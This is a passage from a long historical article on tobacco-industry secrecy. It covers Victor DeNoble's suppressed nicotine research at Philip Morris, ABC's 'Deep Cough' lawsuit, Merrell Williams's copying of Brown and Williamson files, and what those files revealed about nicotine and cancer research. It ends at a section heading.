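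At least three earlier studies had reported that rats would take nicotine, but they used food in the procedure, so it was hard to tell how much of the lever-pressing was due to nicotine. DeNoble's group managed without food by delivering each dose in three or four seconds instead of eleven to thirteen. The group then gave some rats mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, and those rats did not take nicotine. Other rats received hexamethonium, which blocks nicotine's effects only in the rest of the body, and they kept pressing the lever, which showed that the rats were taking nicotine for its effect on the brain.

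This made nicotine a reinforcer, meaning something an animal will keep working to get. Physical dependence, by contrast, means that the body has adapted to a drug, so that stopping causes withdrawal symptoms. To test for withdrawal, DeNoble and Mele gave rats nicotine regularly and then took it away, and they saw no change in the animals' behaviour. In another experiment, designed by Mele, they injected nicotine into rats that were pressing a lever for food. It disrupted the rats' performance at first, but less so after repeated injections, and it took higher doses to produce the original effect. The rats had developed tolerance, one of the traditional signs of an addictive drug.

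DeNoble did not think he had proved that nicotine was addictive. While at Philip Morris, he wrote memos explaining to senior managers that a reinforcer is not necessarily addictive. He also called nicotine a "weak reinforcer", because rats would not work as hard for it as for cocaine. But this is weak evidence about people, since alcohol is a weak reinforcer in rats too. DeNoble and Mele's failure to find withdrawal was not conclusive either, because they had checked whether rats kept up their usual lever-pressing, which a rat in mild withdrawal might well do. Muelken, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *A Two-Day Continuous Nicotine Infusion Is Sufficient to Demonstrate Nicotine Withdrawal*, detected withdrawal in rats with a more sensitive test, which measures how strongly an animal responds to electrical stimulation of the brain's reward system.

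The group's most commercially sensitive finding was about acetaldehyde, another chemical in cigarette smoke. Doses of nicotine and acetaldehyde that were too small to interest rats on their own became reinforcing when combined. Executives in New York asked which ratio was most reinforcing, and the preliminary answer was one to one. A colleague then found that the amounts of the two chemicals in existing brands predicted their sales, with 96 per cent accuracy according to notes of a 1982 meeting. This was a correlation, and DeNoble did not know of the company ever using the research to change a cigarette.

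### The withdrawn paper and the closed laboratory

DeNoble asked permission to publish the self-administration study in the autumn of 1982. The request went through his managers and the legal department in New York, and the company approved it in January 1983. *Psychopharmacology* accepted the paper after peer review and planned to print it that September, but in July his superiors told him to withdraw it. DeNoble could not recall the exact reason, but thought they had called the work sensitive and the timing wrong.

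By then the research had alarmed people in New York. After DeNoble presented it there in late 1982, Ross Millhiser, a senior executive, asked him why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". A few months later lawyers arrived at the laboratory and spent about six months reviewing and copying its documents. In November 1983 the company's president, Shep Pollack, came to watch the rats and asked whether this meant nicotine was addicting. The lawyer with him, Fred Newman, told DeNoble not to answer, then asked whether a government agency would use the same test, and DeNoble said it would.

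On 5 April 1984 a manager praised DeNoble's work, then told him to switch off the equipment and kill the animals. DeNoble remembered being told that the research was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. When he went back the following week to open a safe, the cages, equipment and data were gone. The company offered him a much lesser job, a cash settlement, or his salary while he looked for work elsewhere. He took the salary and quickly found a job at a drug company.

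DeNoble's account of these conversations depends on what he remembered some twenty years later. The company's treatment of the research is better documented, and it varied with the results.

| Research | Result | What Philip Morris did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-administration | Rats worked for nicotine because of its effect on the brain | Approved publication, then ordered DeNoble to withdraw the paper |
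| Tolerance | Repeated doses had less effect | Refused permission to publish |
| Withdrawal | No change in behaviour when nicotine stopped | Encouraged publication |
| Nicotine with acetaldehyde | The combination was more reinforcing than either alone | Treated the work as highly confidential and gave acetaldehyde a code name |

The withdrawal study was the only one DeNoble remembered the company encouraging him to publish. In a 1983 memo recommending DeNoble for promotion, his manager, Jim Charles, described its finding as "most important for PM and the industry" because it suggested that nicotine did not cause physical dependence. A Philip Morris vice president pointed out after the April hearing that companies often keep research secret for commercial reasons. That does not explain why the company treated this study differently from the one that found tolerance, because a rival could learn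 as much from either.

After leaving Philip Morris, DeNoble asked the company for permission to publish, and it refused. In 1986 he and Mele spoke at two conferences and sent two papers to *Psychopharmacology* anyway. A company lawyer wrote to them after each conference to say that they had broken their agreements, and warned in the second letter that any further breach would "result in action being taken". One paper, on the parts of the brain that nicotine affects, had already gone to press, but they withdrew the self-administration paper for the second time. It was still unpublished when DeNoble testified in the government's suit.

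### Which of Campbell's points hold

Campbell had said on 14 April that it was false to accuse Philip Morris of suppressing a finding that nicotine was addictive. He said DeNoble had published two full papers and five abstracts on related questions, but none of these was the self-administration study. The company's written defence was even weaker. Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* (1994) quotes a statement that Philip Morris had never sought an injunction against DeNoble's research and had once told him not to publish because he had skipped its review process. The company didn't need an injunction, because a manager's order or a lawyer's letter was enough. And DeNoble had not skipped the review in 1983, because the company had reviewed and approved the paper.

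Campbell's claims about the paper's contents were better supported. He quoted its statement that ending prolonged access to nicotine "does not result in physiological dependency", and said that it did not conclude that nicotine was addictive. DeNoble's own testimony supports both points. The Deseret News was therefore wrong to report that Philip Morris's researchers had reached the Surgeon General's conclusion five years before he did. But they had found evidence of reinforcement, which was one of the Surgeon General's three criteria for addiction, while physical dependence was not.

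Campbell also argued that the paper contained little that was new. According to Frontline's transcript, he said that other researchers had already reported that nicotine was reinforcing, and that in the Surgeon General's view, government-supported research had shown this conclusively by 1981. Jack Henningfield, a government scientist, had told the subcommittee that he could not cite the paper in his reviews because it was unpublished, but Campbell said that Henningfield had cited it in 1984. DeNoble, a friend of Henningfield's from their postdoctoral days, had sent him a draft.

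The basic result had been published, but the better experiment had not. Henningfield said that withdrawing the paper had set the field back at least six years, until Canadian researchers did similar work. Corrigall and Coen (1989), in *Nicotine maintains robust self-administration in rats on a limited-access schedule*, reported that rats in Toronto would work for nicotine, and that mecamylamine reduced their lever-pressing while hexamethonium did not. Philip Morris had obtained the same pattern by 1983. Le Foll, Wertheim and Goldberg (2007), in *High Reinforcing Efficacy of Nicotine in Non-Human Primates*, still described a "persistent controversy" about whether animals would take nicotine.

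Philip Morris's reason for doing the research mattered to the FDA at least as much as the results, because the agency still needed evidence of intent. DeNoble could say that all the company's nicotine research assumed that people smoke mainly for nicotine's rewarding effect on the brain. He never saw a company document on nicotine research that mentioned taste, although Campbell had told Congress that nicotine contributes to the taste of cigarettes. The Roanoke Times (1994) reported that Wyden went further and called the search for a nicotine substitute additional proof that companies control the nicotine in cigarettes. The search didn't prove this, because Philip Morris never sold a cigarette containing a substitute. But the company was looking for a chemical with the same effect on the brain, so it presumably thought its customers wanted that effect.

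### Deep Cough and the $10 billion lawsuit

On 28 February 1994, ABC's programme *Day One* interviewed a former R.J. Reynolds manager, with face and voice disguised, whom the press came to call "Deep Cough". The programme was about reconstituted tobacco, a sheet that companies make from stems and scraps. They wash the nicotine and other soluble compounds out of this material and later put most of them back. Deep Cough said that companies could control precisely how much nicotine went back, and that they put it in "to keep the consumer happy".

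The process was real, and few people outside the industry knew about it. But ABC overstated its story. The correspondent, John Martin, asked an R.J. Reynolds scientist why the company was "artificially spiking" its cigarettes with nicotine, which most viewers would take to mean adding extra. The programme also showed lorries and shipping records to suggest that Philip Morris was bringing in nicotine from outside. On 24 March Philip Morris sued ABC for $10 billion, and R.J. Reynolds later sued as well.

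*Up in Smoke* (Shepard, 1995) details the weaknesses in ABC's case. The worst were in the unbroadcast parts of the Deep Cough interview. The source said no when asked repeatedly whether companies were boosting nicotine levels, and no again when asked whether they put nicotine in to help keep smokers addicted. Deep Cough had also said that companies could vary the nicotine in reconstituted tobacco and were afraid of being regulated for it. The interview therefore supported the claim that companies controlled nicotine, but not the claim of "spiking".

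Philip Morris had to prove that the report was wrong and that ABC had doubted it or been reckless about whether it was true. The case therefore depended largely on what the journalists knew and why they believed their source, Deep Cough. ABC had promised not to identify the source, so it could not call Deep Cough to testify and fill gaps in the journalists' account.

Philip Morris also challenged the promise. According to Kirtley's *Striving to Unmask Anonymous Sources* (1995), the company subpoenaed American Express, United Airlines, Hertz and two telephone companies for records that might show where ABC's reporters had gone and whom they had called. In Virginia, a company could overcome a reporter's right to protect a source if it had a compelling need for relevant information that it could not get any other way. In January 1995 Judge T.J. Markow ruled that Philip Morris had met this test.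 He ordered ABC to name Deep Cough and ordered the other companies to hand over their records, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Phillip Morris wins access to ABC News reporters' records* (1995).

Markow soon suspended the order for the records, but American Express had already sent its own. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted that these included the records of at least six journalists with no connection to the case. Markow barred Philip Morris from using the American Express records. In July he withdrew his original order, finding that the company had not shown that its need was compelling or that it had no other way to identify the source. Deep Cough stayed anonymous, but ABC had spent months in court, and its staff now worried that future sources would be afraid to talk.

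ABC settled on 21 August 1995, six weeks after winning that ruling. Its outside lawyers reportedly gave it a 65 per cent chance of winning at trial, but the jury would have come from Richmond, where Philip Morris was a major employer. Thomas Murphy, the chairman of ABC's parent company, had also been on the board of Texaco when a jury ordered it to pay $10.5 billion. ABC apologised on air and agreed to pay the tobacco companies' legal fees, reportedly $15 million.

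*ABC's Apology* (Shepard, 1995) reproduces the text of the apology, in which the network admitted that it had been wrong to say Philip Morris brought in significant quantities of nicotine from elsewhere. ABC did not withdraw its main allegation, that companies used reconstituted tobacco to control nicotine and keep people smoking. Few newspapers printed the text, but Philip Morris bought about 700 full-page advertisements headed "Apology accepted". Martin and the producer, Walt Bogdanich, had both refused to sign the apology, and ABC forbade them to defend themselves in public.

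Most of this damage came from careless wording and selective editing, and a named source would not have prevented it. Anonymity made the mistakes harder to defend and the lawsuit more expensive. The damage may also have extended to other reporting. On the day Philip Morris sued, another ABC programme told the documentary maker Martin Koughan to rework a film about tobacco marketing, and ABC never showed it. Koughan blamed intimidation, while an ABC executive called the film "boring". Mother Jones' *See for yourself* (1996) published clips so that readers could judge the film themselves. Fear of a similar suit soon influenced CBS as well.

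Some of ABC's defenders credited the programme with starting the FDA's campaign against tobacco. That is doubtful, because Kessler's letter came out three days before the broadcast. An aide to Waxman claimed only that the programme had "enhanced efforts underway".

### Former employees who gave their names

In March 1996 the FDA released statements from three former Philip Morris employees and named them. One was William Farone, whom Schwartz (1999) describes in *Reengineering* as a former top scientist at the company. Farone and Ian Uydess, another company scientist, had known of DeNoble's work. The third, Jerome Rivers, had worked in manufacturing. They said that Philip Morris could and did control the nicotine in its cigarettes, which the company denied.

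Their statements supported ABC's allegation, which the network had refused to withdraw. They also contradicted Campbell, who had testified that Philip Morris did not "manipulate nor independently control" nicotine. Philip Morris could dispute their statements, but it did not need to subpoena telephone records to identify them.

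## How Merrell Williams copied and delivered the files

Merrell Williams knew far less about tobacco than scientists such as DeNoble and Farone, but he had about 4,000 pages of Brown and Williamson's papers.

### The document project

Williams joined Wyatt, Tarrant and Combs, Kentucky's largest law firm, in January 1988 at $9 an hour. *Stealing the Truth* (Pringle, 1996), a profile that draws on an interview with him, reports that he had a doctorate in theatre and had taught speech and drama, but by then was raking leaves and working as a handyman in Louisville.

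Brown and Williamson had hired the firm to sort thousands of memos, cables and reports that might matter in lawsuits over smokers' deaths. Reviewing files before an opposing lawyer asks for them gives a company's own lawyers time to prepare explanations and decide which papers to withhold as privileged. Freeland's *Merrell Williams Who Gave or Sold Tobacco Documents to Scruggs Dies* notes that Williams was one of about a dozen people who read through the boxes. They classified each document and marked the sensitive ones for the lawyers to review. Williams didn't need scientific training to pick out the damaging papers, because recognising them was a large part of the job. Publishers Weekly's *Assuming the Risk* (1999), a review of a book about the case, listed letting "washed-up paralegals" index the industry's most secret documents among the industry's own mistakes.

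At first Williams only took notes, which he hid in his socks and wrote up at home. Around Christmas 1988 he started taking documents. Supervisors watched the paralegals, and a guard at the door was supposed to check bags, so Williams hid the papers inside an old corset that he wore under his clothes. The papers crackled as he walked, so he carried a packet of crisps to explain the noise. The Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* adds that he also cut a slit in the lining of his overcoat.

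Williams copied the papers and returned the originals. Pringle says he did this during his lunch hour, while according to the Ramsey Law Library he used copy shops late at night and took the originals back the next morning. He may well have done both over four years. The firm seems not to have known until his lawyer told it in 1993.

### The people who turned him down

Williams smoked Kool, a Brown and Williamson brand. He said the papers horrified him because of what smoking might have done to his body, and because he felt that working on them had made him part of a conspiracy. In 1990 he went for a walk in the woods of eastern Kentucky and came back believing that God wanted people to see the papers. "I am not saying that God said, 'Steal documents', but after that I did," he told Pringle. He had been taking them for more than a year before that. The walk may explain why he decided to publish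 them, but he must have had another reason for starting to take them.

Williams drove two boxes of copies to a friend's house in Florida for safekeeping and began looking for someone to use them. He tried Richard Daynard, the law professor who supported smokers' lawsuits, and Morton Mintz, a retired *Washington Post* reporter. Both thought the company was bound to sue anyone who published the papers, and Daynard told Williams he would go to jail.

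Williams also approached Alan Morrison, who ran a public-interest law group he had founded with the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. Morrison looked for a lawyer to represent Williams without a fee but could not find one. He explained in Bergman and Docherty's *Inside the Tobacco Deal* (1998), a television documentary, that everybody involved would run substantial risks because the papers came from lawyers' files. A lawyer who uses an opponent's privileged documents can face professional discipline or removal from the case, and Williams had no money to pay a lawyer for taking that risk.

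In June 1992 Williams approached a federal prosecutor's office that was looking into allegations of fraud at the Council for Tobacco Research, through which the companies jointly funded research, but nothing came of it. The Los Angeles Times obituary that mentions this does not give the prosecutor's reason. Daynard, Mintz and Morrison, at least, seem to have accepted that the documents were important, but they were afraid of what would happen to anyone who handled them.

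### The $2.5 million demand

The law firm laid Williams off in March 1992, and he walked past the guard with a last bundle of documents in his box of personal belongings. Some accounts date his quintuple heart bypass to the same month, but Pringle and the Los Angeles Times obituary date it to 1993. The later date is more likely because, in Pringle's account, Williams confided in a Louisville lawyer, Fox DeMoisey, soon after the operation, and DeMoisey wrote to Williams's former employer in July 1993.

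The letter did not name Williams. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Lawyers Try to Smoke Out Possible Mole*, which draws on the Kentucky court filings, DeMoisey wrote that he had a client who blamed smoking for his ill health and had worked on the firm's document project. The letter said the client had copied and removed papers because they revealed a "fraud and hoax". DeMoisey recognised that the papers might be privileged and said he had advised his client to return them. But he asked the firm to keep them handy, because if it would not settle the health claim, he would sue and immediately demand them in discovery.

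Williams could not safely use his copies in court, but as a plaintiff he could ask the company to produce the same documents. Lawyers for other smokers had the same right but did not know which documents to request.

DeMoisey proposed that the company pay $2.5 million, with $750,000 going to Williams and $1.75 million to his children over time. Williams claimed that Brown and Williamson's cigarettes had damaged his heart and that reading its documents had distressed him. In *The Assault on the Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Doctrine* (2002), Robert McDermott, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, calls this an attempt to extort money. DeMoisey presented it as an offer to settle an injury claim, which lawyers routinely make. But tobacco companies had never paid a smoker anything, and Williams's injury claim was no stronger than hundreds they had already defeated, so the company would have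 been paying mainly to keep the documents out of court.

In 1993 Williams was apparently prepared to accept a deal that would have kept at least some of the papers secret, which counts against his account of himself as a crusader. But he had been offering the papers to the industry's opponents since 1990, and he would hardly have started with a law professor if he cared only about money. Former colleagues at the law firm described him in sworn statements as "devious and dishonest", though the firm had collected those statements for its lawsuit against him. Most likely, he wanted both to expose the company and to be paid, and after three years of refusals and a heart operation he cared more about the money than he had at the start.

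### The Kentucky injunction

In September 1993, before DeMoisey had sued, Wyatt, Tarrant and Combs sued Williams in a Kentucky court, according to Silberman, a federal appeal judge who later dealt with the case. Because DeMoisey had not named his client, the firm at first sued an "Unknown Defendant". Brown and Williamson joined the case, and the court ordered Williams to return the documents and not to discuss them.

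The order barred Williams from discussing the papers even with his own lawyers, although his best defence depended on their contents. Attorney-client privilege does not protect communications that a client uses to further a crime or fraud, but DeMoisey could hardly argue that the papers showed a fraud if Williams could not tell him what was in them. Williams complained that even the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer had been free to talk to his lawyer. The court relaxed this part of the order in November 1994, when newspapers had been quoting the documents for six months.

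Williams gave back two boxes of papers and handed over his computer and an inch-thick description he had written of the documents. The company did not know about the copies in Florida and believed, or at least hoped, that this was everything.

### Scruggs, Moore and Waxman

Early in 1994 Williams moved back to the Mississippi coast, where he had spent summers as a child. He went to see Don Barrett, a lawyer who had tried three cases against tobacco companies and lost them all. Barrett brought in Richard Scruggs, who had made millions from asbestos lawsuits. Scruggs was already preparing a suit against the tobacco companies for Mike Moore, Mississippi's attorney general, to recover what the state had spent treating sick smokers.

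Scruggs met Williams in a delicatessen in Jackson. In the Frontline interview *Richard Scruggs*, he recalls that Williams was nervous and obviously ill, and had been drinking. Williams asked two or three times whether Scruggs worked for the FBI, and would not admit to having any documents. Scruggs thought Williams was trying to work out whether the people he was meeting would back him up or turn him in. It took two or three months for Williams to trust Scruggs enough to take him to Orlando, where a friend was keeping the boxes. Scruggs told Williams "These guys are toast" after reading the 1963 memo in which the company's lawyer called nicotine addictive.

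Scruggs telephoned Moore the same day. They first thought of using the papers in Mississippi's lawsuit, but the chief executives had testified to Congress only weeks before. Scruggs and Moore decided that the documents were evidence of a fraud and should go to the lawmakers the executives had misled. About ten days later they flew to Washington in Scruggs's plane and carried two large boxes into Henry Waxman's office.

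Scruggs told Waxman that the papers came from a whistleblower and avoided the word "stolen", though he thought Waxman understood. Scruggs said that Waxman wanted the documents but treated them almost as if they were radioactive, and passed the visitors on to his staff, who went through the boxes eagerly.

Waxman was much safer than anyone else Williams had approached. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause says that nobody may question members of Congress outside Congress about their legislative work. Harold Greene, the federal judge who ruled on the company's subpoenas to Waxman a month later, explained in *Maddox v. Williams* (1994) that the clause protects a congressional committee that uses illegally obtained information in a genuine investigation, as long as its members had no part in obtaining it. A professor or a reporter had no such protection, and neither did Scruggs. The company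 later sued him, but he could afford to defend himself and was working with the state's attorney general.

Waxman received the boxes on or about 6 May 1994, and the *New York Times* published the first report on the documents at almost the same time. It is not clear how the newspaper got them. Scruggs said he never knew but imagined that they had come through Waxman's office, and Bergman and Docherty say they leaked from Congress. The Texas Lawbook says Williams sent boxes to several newspapers himself. If the usual dates are right, Waxman's staff would have had to leak the documents within about a day, which is fast but not impossible. Scruggs and Moore later gave copies to the Justice Department and the FDA.

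Brown and Williamson immediately suspected Williams and obtained an order for him to give a deposition in Louisville, but he did not turn up. By the middle of May he was reportedly hiding in Mississippi and had hired a criminal defence lawyer.

### Theft and privilege

Brown and Williamson called Williams a thief. He sometimes used the word himself, but he resented hearing it from the company and said it was like complaining to a judge that somebody had stolen your dope. He had mostly taken copies, so the company still had its documents and had lost only their secrecy. It remained unclear whether this was a crime. Thomas Wine, the judge in the Kentucky case, said only that what Williams had done "could constitute" crimes. Greene doubted whether "theft" was the right word, and no prosecutor ever charged Williams. The Clarion-Ledger (1999) reported that a judge in a Mississippi smoking case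 that year would not let the companies' lawyers refer to stolen documents in front of the jury, preferring the phrase "taken with or without authorization".

Williams seems to have broken his word, since the company said he had signed two agreements never to disclose clients' documents. He also plainly disobeyed the court's order when he gave the papers to Scruggs. Judge Wine accepted that Williams might have found information that contradicted the companies' public claims, but did not think this justified his actions.

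Greene gave the best answer to this. He held that people have a constitutional right to tell the government about violations of federal law, and that this right overrides private contract claims. Otherwise, he pointed out, a company could hide evidence of any danger to the public by calling it stolen property. But Greene was deciding only whether Brown and Williamson could force Waxman to hand over the documents, and he expressed no opinion on whether Williams owed the company damages. The appeal court upheld his decision for different reasons and, as McDermott notes, distanced itself from some of his views. His argument also fits the delivery to Waxman better than Williams's earlier delivery to private lawyers who were planning to sue.

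The objection about privilege is more serious. McDermott says that many of the documents were privileged on their face, and that no court could restore their secrecy once copies had spread so widely. Clients, whether innocent or guilty, need to speak frankly to their lawyers, and they cannot do so if they have to worry that a clerk will publish the file.

Scruggs replied that the company's lawyers had abused the privilege by using it to hide research. If so, the privilege would not have protected those papers. Some of the company's claims may also have been weak. The *Alan B. Morrison papers* at the UCSF Tobacco Control Archives include lists of documents for which opposing lawyers had claimed privilege or had abandoned the claim, although by then the documents had been published and the lawyers had less reason to persist.

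Normally a judge would settle such a dispute by reading the documents in private. Williams made the decision himself, although his only legal training was as a paralegal and he wanted money from the company. But a judge can rule on a document only if somebody knows to ask for it, and until Williams copied the files, most people who knew about them worked for the company or its lawyers.

Brown and Williamson also complained that Williams's selection of documents was biased. He had not taken a random sample, but the company was free to correct the impression by publishing other papers. In May 1994 it released several studies that it said showed nicotine was not addictive.

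### The house, the boat and the $1.5 million

Scruggs provided Williams with a house worth $110,000 and a 30-foot sailing boat worth $15,000, and helped him get a car, or two cars in some accounts. He also paid Williams $3,000 a month for more than a year, nominally for a paralegal job, but Williams did not have to turn up. In a deposition, a lawyer for Brown and Williamson asked Williams why anyone would pay him that much to do nothing, and he answered that it was because of his good looks.

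Both men denied making a deal. Scruggs described the house and the boat as loans that he hoped Williams would one day repay, and said he was offering a "safe harbor" to people who took risks to tell the truth about the industry. McDermott points out that the house loan had no paperwork. When the *St. Petersburg Times* asked Scruggs whether he would have done as much for Williams without the documents, he called it "a hard question" and said, "I don't know."

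None of this changes what is in the papers. A jury can believe a memo that the company's own lawyer wrote in 1963 without trusting Williams, who was not a witness in the 1999 Mississippi trial. The trouble with such payments is that if clerks learn a rich lawyer may reward them for confidential files, some will take files from companies that have done nothing wrong.

Scruggs also had a great deal to gain, and his firm made nearly a billion dollars from the fight against the industry, according to Frontline's *Smoking Gun* (2008). *Smoking Gun* also notes that by then he was serving a five-year prison sentence for bribery. That case was unrelated and does not show that he bribed Williams, but it makes his assurances less convincing.

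Brown and Williamson pursued Williams for several years, seeking more than $1 million in damages and trying to make him admit that he had sold the documents. It also sued him in federal court in Mississippi. The Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed a ruling in that case in February 1996 without giving reasons (*Brown & Williamson v. Williams*, 1996). When Pringle met him later that year, Williams described himself as "a professional defendant" and thought that the company's agents were following him and had tapped his telephone. His third marriage had ended, and he was taking medication for depression.

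The company dropped its suits against Williams and Scruggs, and they agreed not to pursue claims against it. As part of a complicated transaction, Williams received $1.5 million, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported came from Scruggs. That was $1 million less than DeMoisey had asked the company to pay in 1993, when it could still hope to keep the documents secret.

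## What the Brown and Williamson files said

Merrell Williams's papers covered more than thirty years of Brown and Williamson's dealings with its British parent, BAT, and with its own lawyers. The newspapers that first reported on them in 1994 had only part of the collection. Philip Hilts of the *New York Times* had seen about a tenth of it, according to *The Cigarette Papers* (Weiner, 1996), an article for *The Nation*.

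A full set of the files reached Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, and a well-known opponent of the industry. According to Times Higher Education's *Stubbing out the truth*, Glantz put the papers in order and recruited John Slade, a specialist in nicotine addiction, Peter Hanauer for the law, and Lisa Bero and Deborah Barnes for science policy. They added documents from Congress and from the private papers of a former BAT officer, and worked through all of them rather than a sample. On 19 July 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) published their five articles, after sending them to eight reviewers instead of the usual three.

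The overview by Glantz's team, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), concluded that both companies had recognised more than thirty years earlier that nicotine is addictive and that tobacco smoke is "biologically active", a term that included causing cancer. In *AMA Rewrites Tobacco History* (1995), the *Lancet* called the findings "hardly new" because the national media had reported most of them a year before. Reporters had already published the most quotable memos, but mostly one at a time, while Glantz's team could follow how the same companies had handled a subject over two decades.

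### The Yeaman memo

The most famous document is a five-page memo dated 17 July 1963 by Addison Yeaman, Brown and Williamson's general counsel. Its title, according to SourceWatch's *Moreover, nicotine is addictive*, was "Implications of Battelle Hippo I & II and the Griffith Filter". Hippo was nicotine research that BAT had commissioned from Battelle, a private laboratory. Robert Griffith, a Brown and Williamson researcher, had developed the filter. Yeaman wrote the memo six months before the Surgeon General's committee reported on smoking, and wanted to settle how the industry should respond.

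PBS Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo* reproduces long extracts. Yeaman expected the committee to blame smoking for disease, and thought the industry could no longer just answer "not proven". In his view, it had to either disprove the charge or find the harmful constituents of smoke and show that it could remove them. Either would require heavy spending on lung cancer research. He considered the companies' existing joint research committee inadequate because they had conceived it as "a public relations gesture" (quoted in PBS Frontline's *Act I, Scene 2*). He thought the odds were "greatly against" clearing cigarettes altogether, and that some combination of constituents would more probably turn out to cause cancer or make it more likely.

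Yeaman wanted the research partly so that the industry could attack the Surgeon General's report for its gaps and its reliance on statistics. Until the industry had accepted responsibility for finding the truth, he would oppose both attacking the report and giving smokers assurances unsupported by research.

He also proposed that companies voluntarily put a warning on the packet that "excessive use" might harm "susceptible persons". He joked that he had no wish to be tarred and feathered for suggesting it. With one exception, the companies had won the cases that reached judgment by arguing that smokers had assumed the risk, and he thought a warning would secure that defence against future claims. He was less confident about people who had already fallen ill. The companies could say that these smokers had had access to the same knowledge as the manufacturers, but a jury might decide that the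 seller had "lulled" the buyer and ought to have made the product safer.

Yeaman then turned to nicotine. Battelle had compared it with new tranquillisers and thought it better in some respects, because it helped the body respond to stress and regulated weight. "Moreover, nicotine is addictive," Yeaman added. He concluded that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". He imagined selling worried smokers a filter that would remove whatever scientists currently suspected while delivering "a nice jolt of nicotine". With such a filter, the company could beat Kent, a Lorillard brand that some smokers believed was safer. He also thought the company would have a moral obligation to share the invention with its competitors.

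Frontline's commentary misreads Yeaman as admitting that cigarettes cause lung cancer. He listed lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema as things "we will assume the Surgeon General's committee to say", and went on, "We challenge those charges." His pessimism about disproving them is damaging, but it was a prediction rather than an admission. He did not qualify the sentence about addiction in this way. Yeaman was not a pharmacologist, so his opinion is weak evidence about nicotine, but it reveals a good deal about what one of the company's most senior officials believed after reading its research.

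The company did not share that research with the government. On 3 July, two weeks before the memo, Yeaman had cabled that submitting the Battelle or Griffith work to the Surgeon General was "undesirable", according to PBS Frontline's *Act I, Scene 3*. The Surgeon General's committee then classed smoking as a habituation without having seen the work. The results probably would not have changed its mind, since it used the World Health Organization's definitions and the Hippo studies were mostly about hormones and appetite.

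The memo became more dangerous to Brown and Williamson with each year of denials. Because a company lawyer had written it, the company could try to withhold it as privileged.

### Mad Hatter, Hippo and Ariel

BAT had been studying why people smoke since at least 1959, when it began a project named Mad Hatter, according to SourceWatch's *Project Mad Hatter*. The first stage, which cost 16,000 Swiss francs, was a survey of the scientific literature on "demanding habits." In the next stage, researchers were to measure how much nicotine moderate and heavy smokers took in and got rid of.

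Project Hippo came next. According to SourceWatch's *Project Hippo I*, which summarises a final report from January 1962, nicotine stimulated the release of a pituitary hormone involved in the body's response to stress, reduced appetite and released fatty acids into the blood. These effects offered a physical explanation of why smokers might find cigarettes useful, though none of them amounts to addiction. Battelle also produced a paper titled "A Tentative Hypothesis on Nicotine Addiction". The scientists evidently thought addiction needed explaining, although the industry's spokesmen did not accept that it existed.

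At a BAT research conference in Southampton in 1962, Sir Charles Ellis, one of the company's leading scientists, called nicotine "a very fine drug". He praised smoking as a way of taking it, saying it had psychological advantages and a built-in control against absorbing too much. In 1964 the Surgeon General's committee made a similar observation about dose, but counted it as a reason not to call tobacco addictive.

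Ellis held patents for Ariel, a device that gave the user nicotine with much less tar. It looked like a cigarette with a tube inside. *Electronic Cigarettes and Youth in the United States* explains that burning tobacco in the outer layer would heat the tube and vaporise the nicotine in it. In the patents, BAT acknowledged that nicotine's action on smokers was at least partly physiological, according to *The Cigarette Papers Project Ariel*, an extract from the book that Glantz's team published in 1996. Patents are public, so anyone who knew where to look could read this part of the company's thinking.

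BAT never sold Ariel, and accounts differ as to why. Frontline attributes this to an overpowering dose of nicotine. Usborne reported in 1994 that, according to the documents, a safer cigarette would have made the ordinary ones look bad. *Electronic Cigarettes and Youth* adds that the design may have been imperfect and that the company had little reason to compete with its own cigarettes while they were popular and unregulated. These explanations are compatible, but the company is much more to blame under some than others. The government later argued in court that tobacco companies had deliberately held back less hazardous cigarettes, but the judge found that it had not proved this.

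These projects were valuable to the FDA as evidence of the companies' intent. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995), the second of the JAMA articles, covers research and correspondence from 1962 to 1984. Throughout that time, employees of the two companies treated nicotine as the drug that explained why people use tobacco, although officials wrote openly about "addiction" only in the earlier years. The article concludes that the companies intended to affect the function of the body with nicotine, which is almost word for word the legal definition of a drug that Kessler was trying to satisfy.

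### "Zephyr" and the mice

In a 1957 research report, BAT scientists used "zephyr" as a code word for lung cancer. They noted that surveys had led to the idea of a "causal relation between zephyr and tobacco smoking". The code word suggests that they were nervous about who might read the report, but it does not show that they knew anything secret, because outside researchers had published the surveys.

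The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Sought to Cull Studies as 'Deadwood'* (1994) quotes the minutes of a 1962 BAT research conference at which the research director, Green, suggested adopting "the attitude that the causal link between smoking and lung cancer was proven". He proposed this as a working assumption rather than a research finding, and said that then, at least, they could not be any worse off. Anthony McCormick, a member of BAT's board, replied that the company had to think of its employees, retailers and tobacco farmers, and was in "much too responsible a position" to say publicly that its product caused lung cancer, "whatever you might think privately".

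BAT and its affiliates decided to run a large secret research programme to either disprove the link or find and remove the harmful constituents. PBS Frontline describes plans for experiments on 6,000 mice at a new laboratory, Harrogate. The longest-running project was Janus, which BAT paid for in Germany from 1965 to 1978. Researchers collected smoke condensate, the tar left when smoke cools, and painted it on mice, which developed tumours. They also compared smoke from different cigarettes and types of tobacco to see which was more toxic.

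BAT spent thirteen years comparing cigarettes through tests on mouse skin, which makes sense only if the results are some guide to what smoke does to people. The industry could fairly have said that a tumour on a mouse's skin does not prove that smoke causes cancer in a human lung.

The companies treated second-hand smoke similarly. Brown and Williamson and BAT began studying it in the mid-1970s, according to *Environmental tobacco smoke* (1995), another of the JAMA articles. BAT's researchers appear to have found that sidestream smoke, which comes off the burning end of a cigarette, contained toxic substances and was biologically active in laboratory tests. In the 1980s the research aimed mainly to design a cigarette that gave off less harmful sidestream smoke. Meanwhile, Brown and Williamson told its employees in a 1979 paper, quoted in PBS Frontline's *Act II, Scene 2*, that campaigners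 against public smoking often used "scare tactics" to make non-smokers think it was hurting them. The industry also attacked the methods of published studies that some of its consultants privately accepted as valid. All this was directly relevant to the bill on smoking in public places that Waxman supported.

### How lawyers controlled the research

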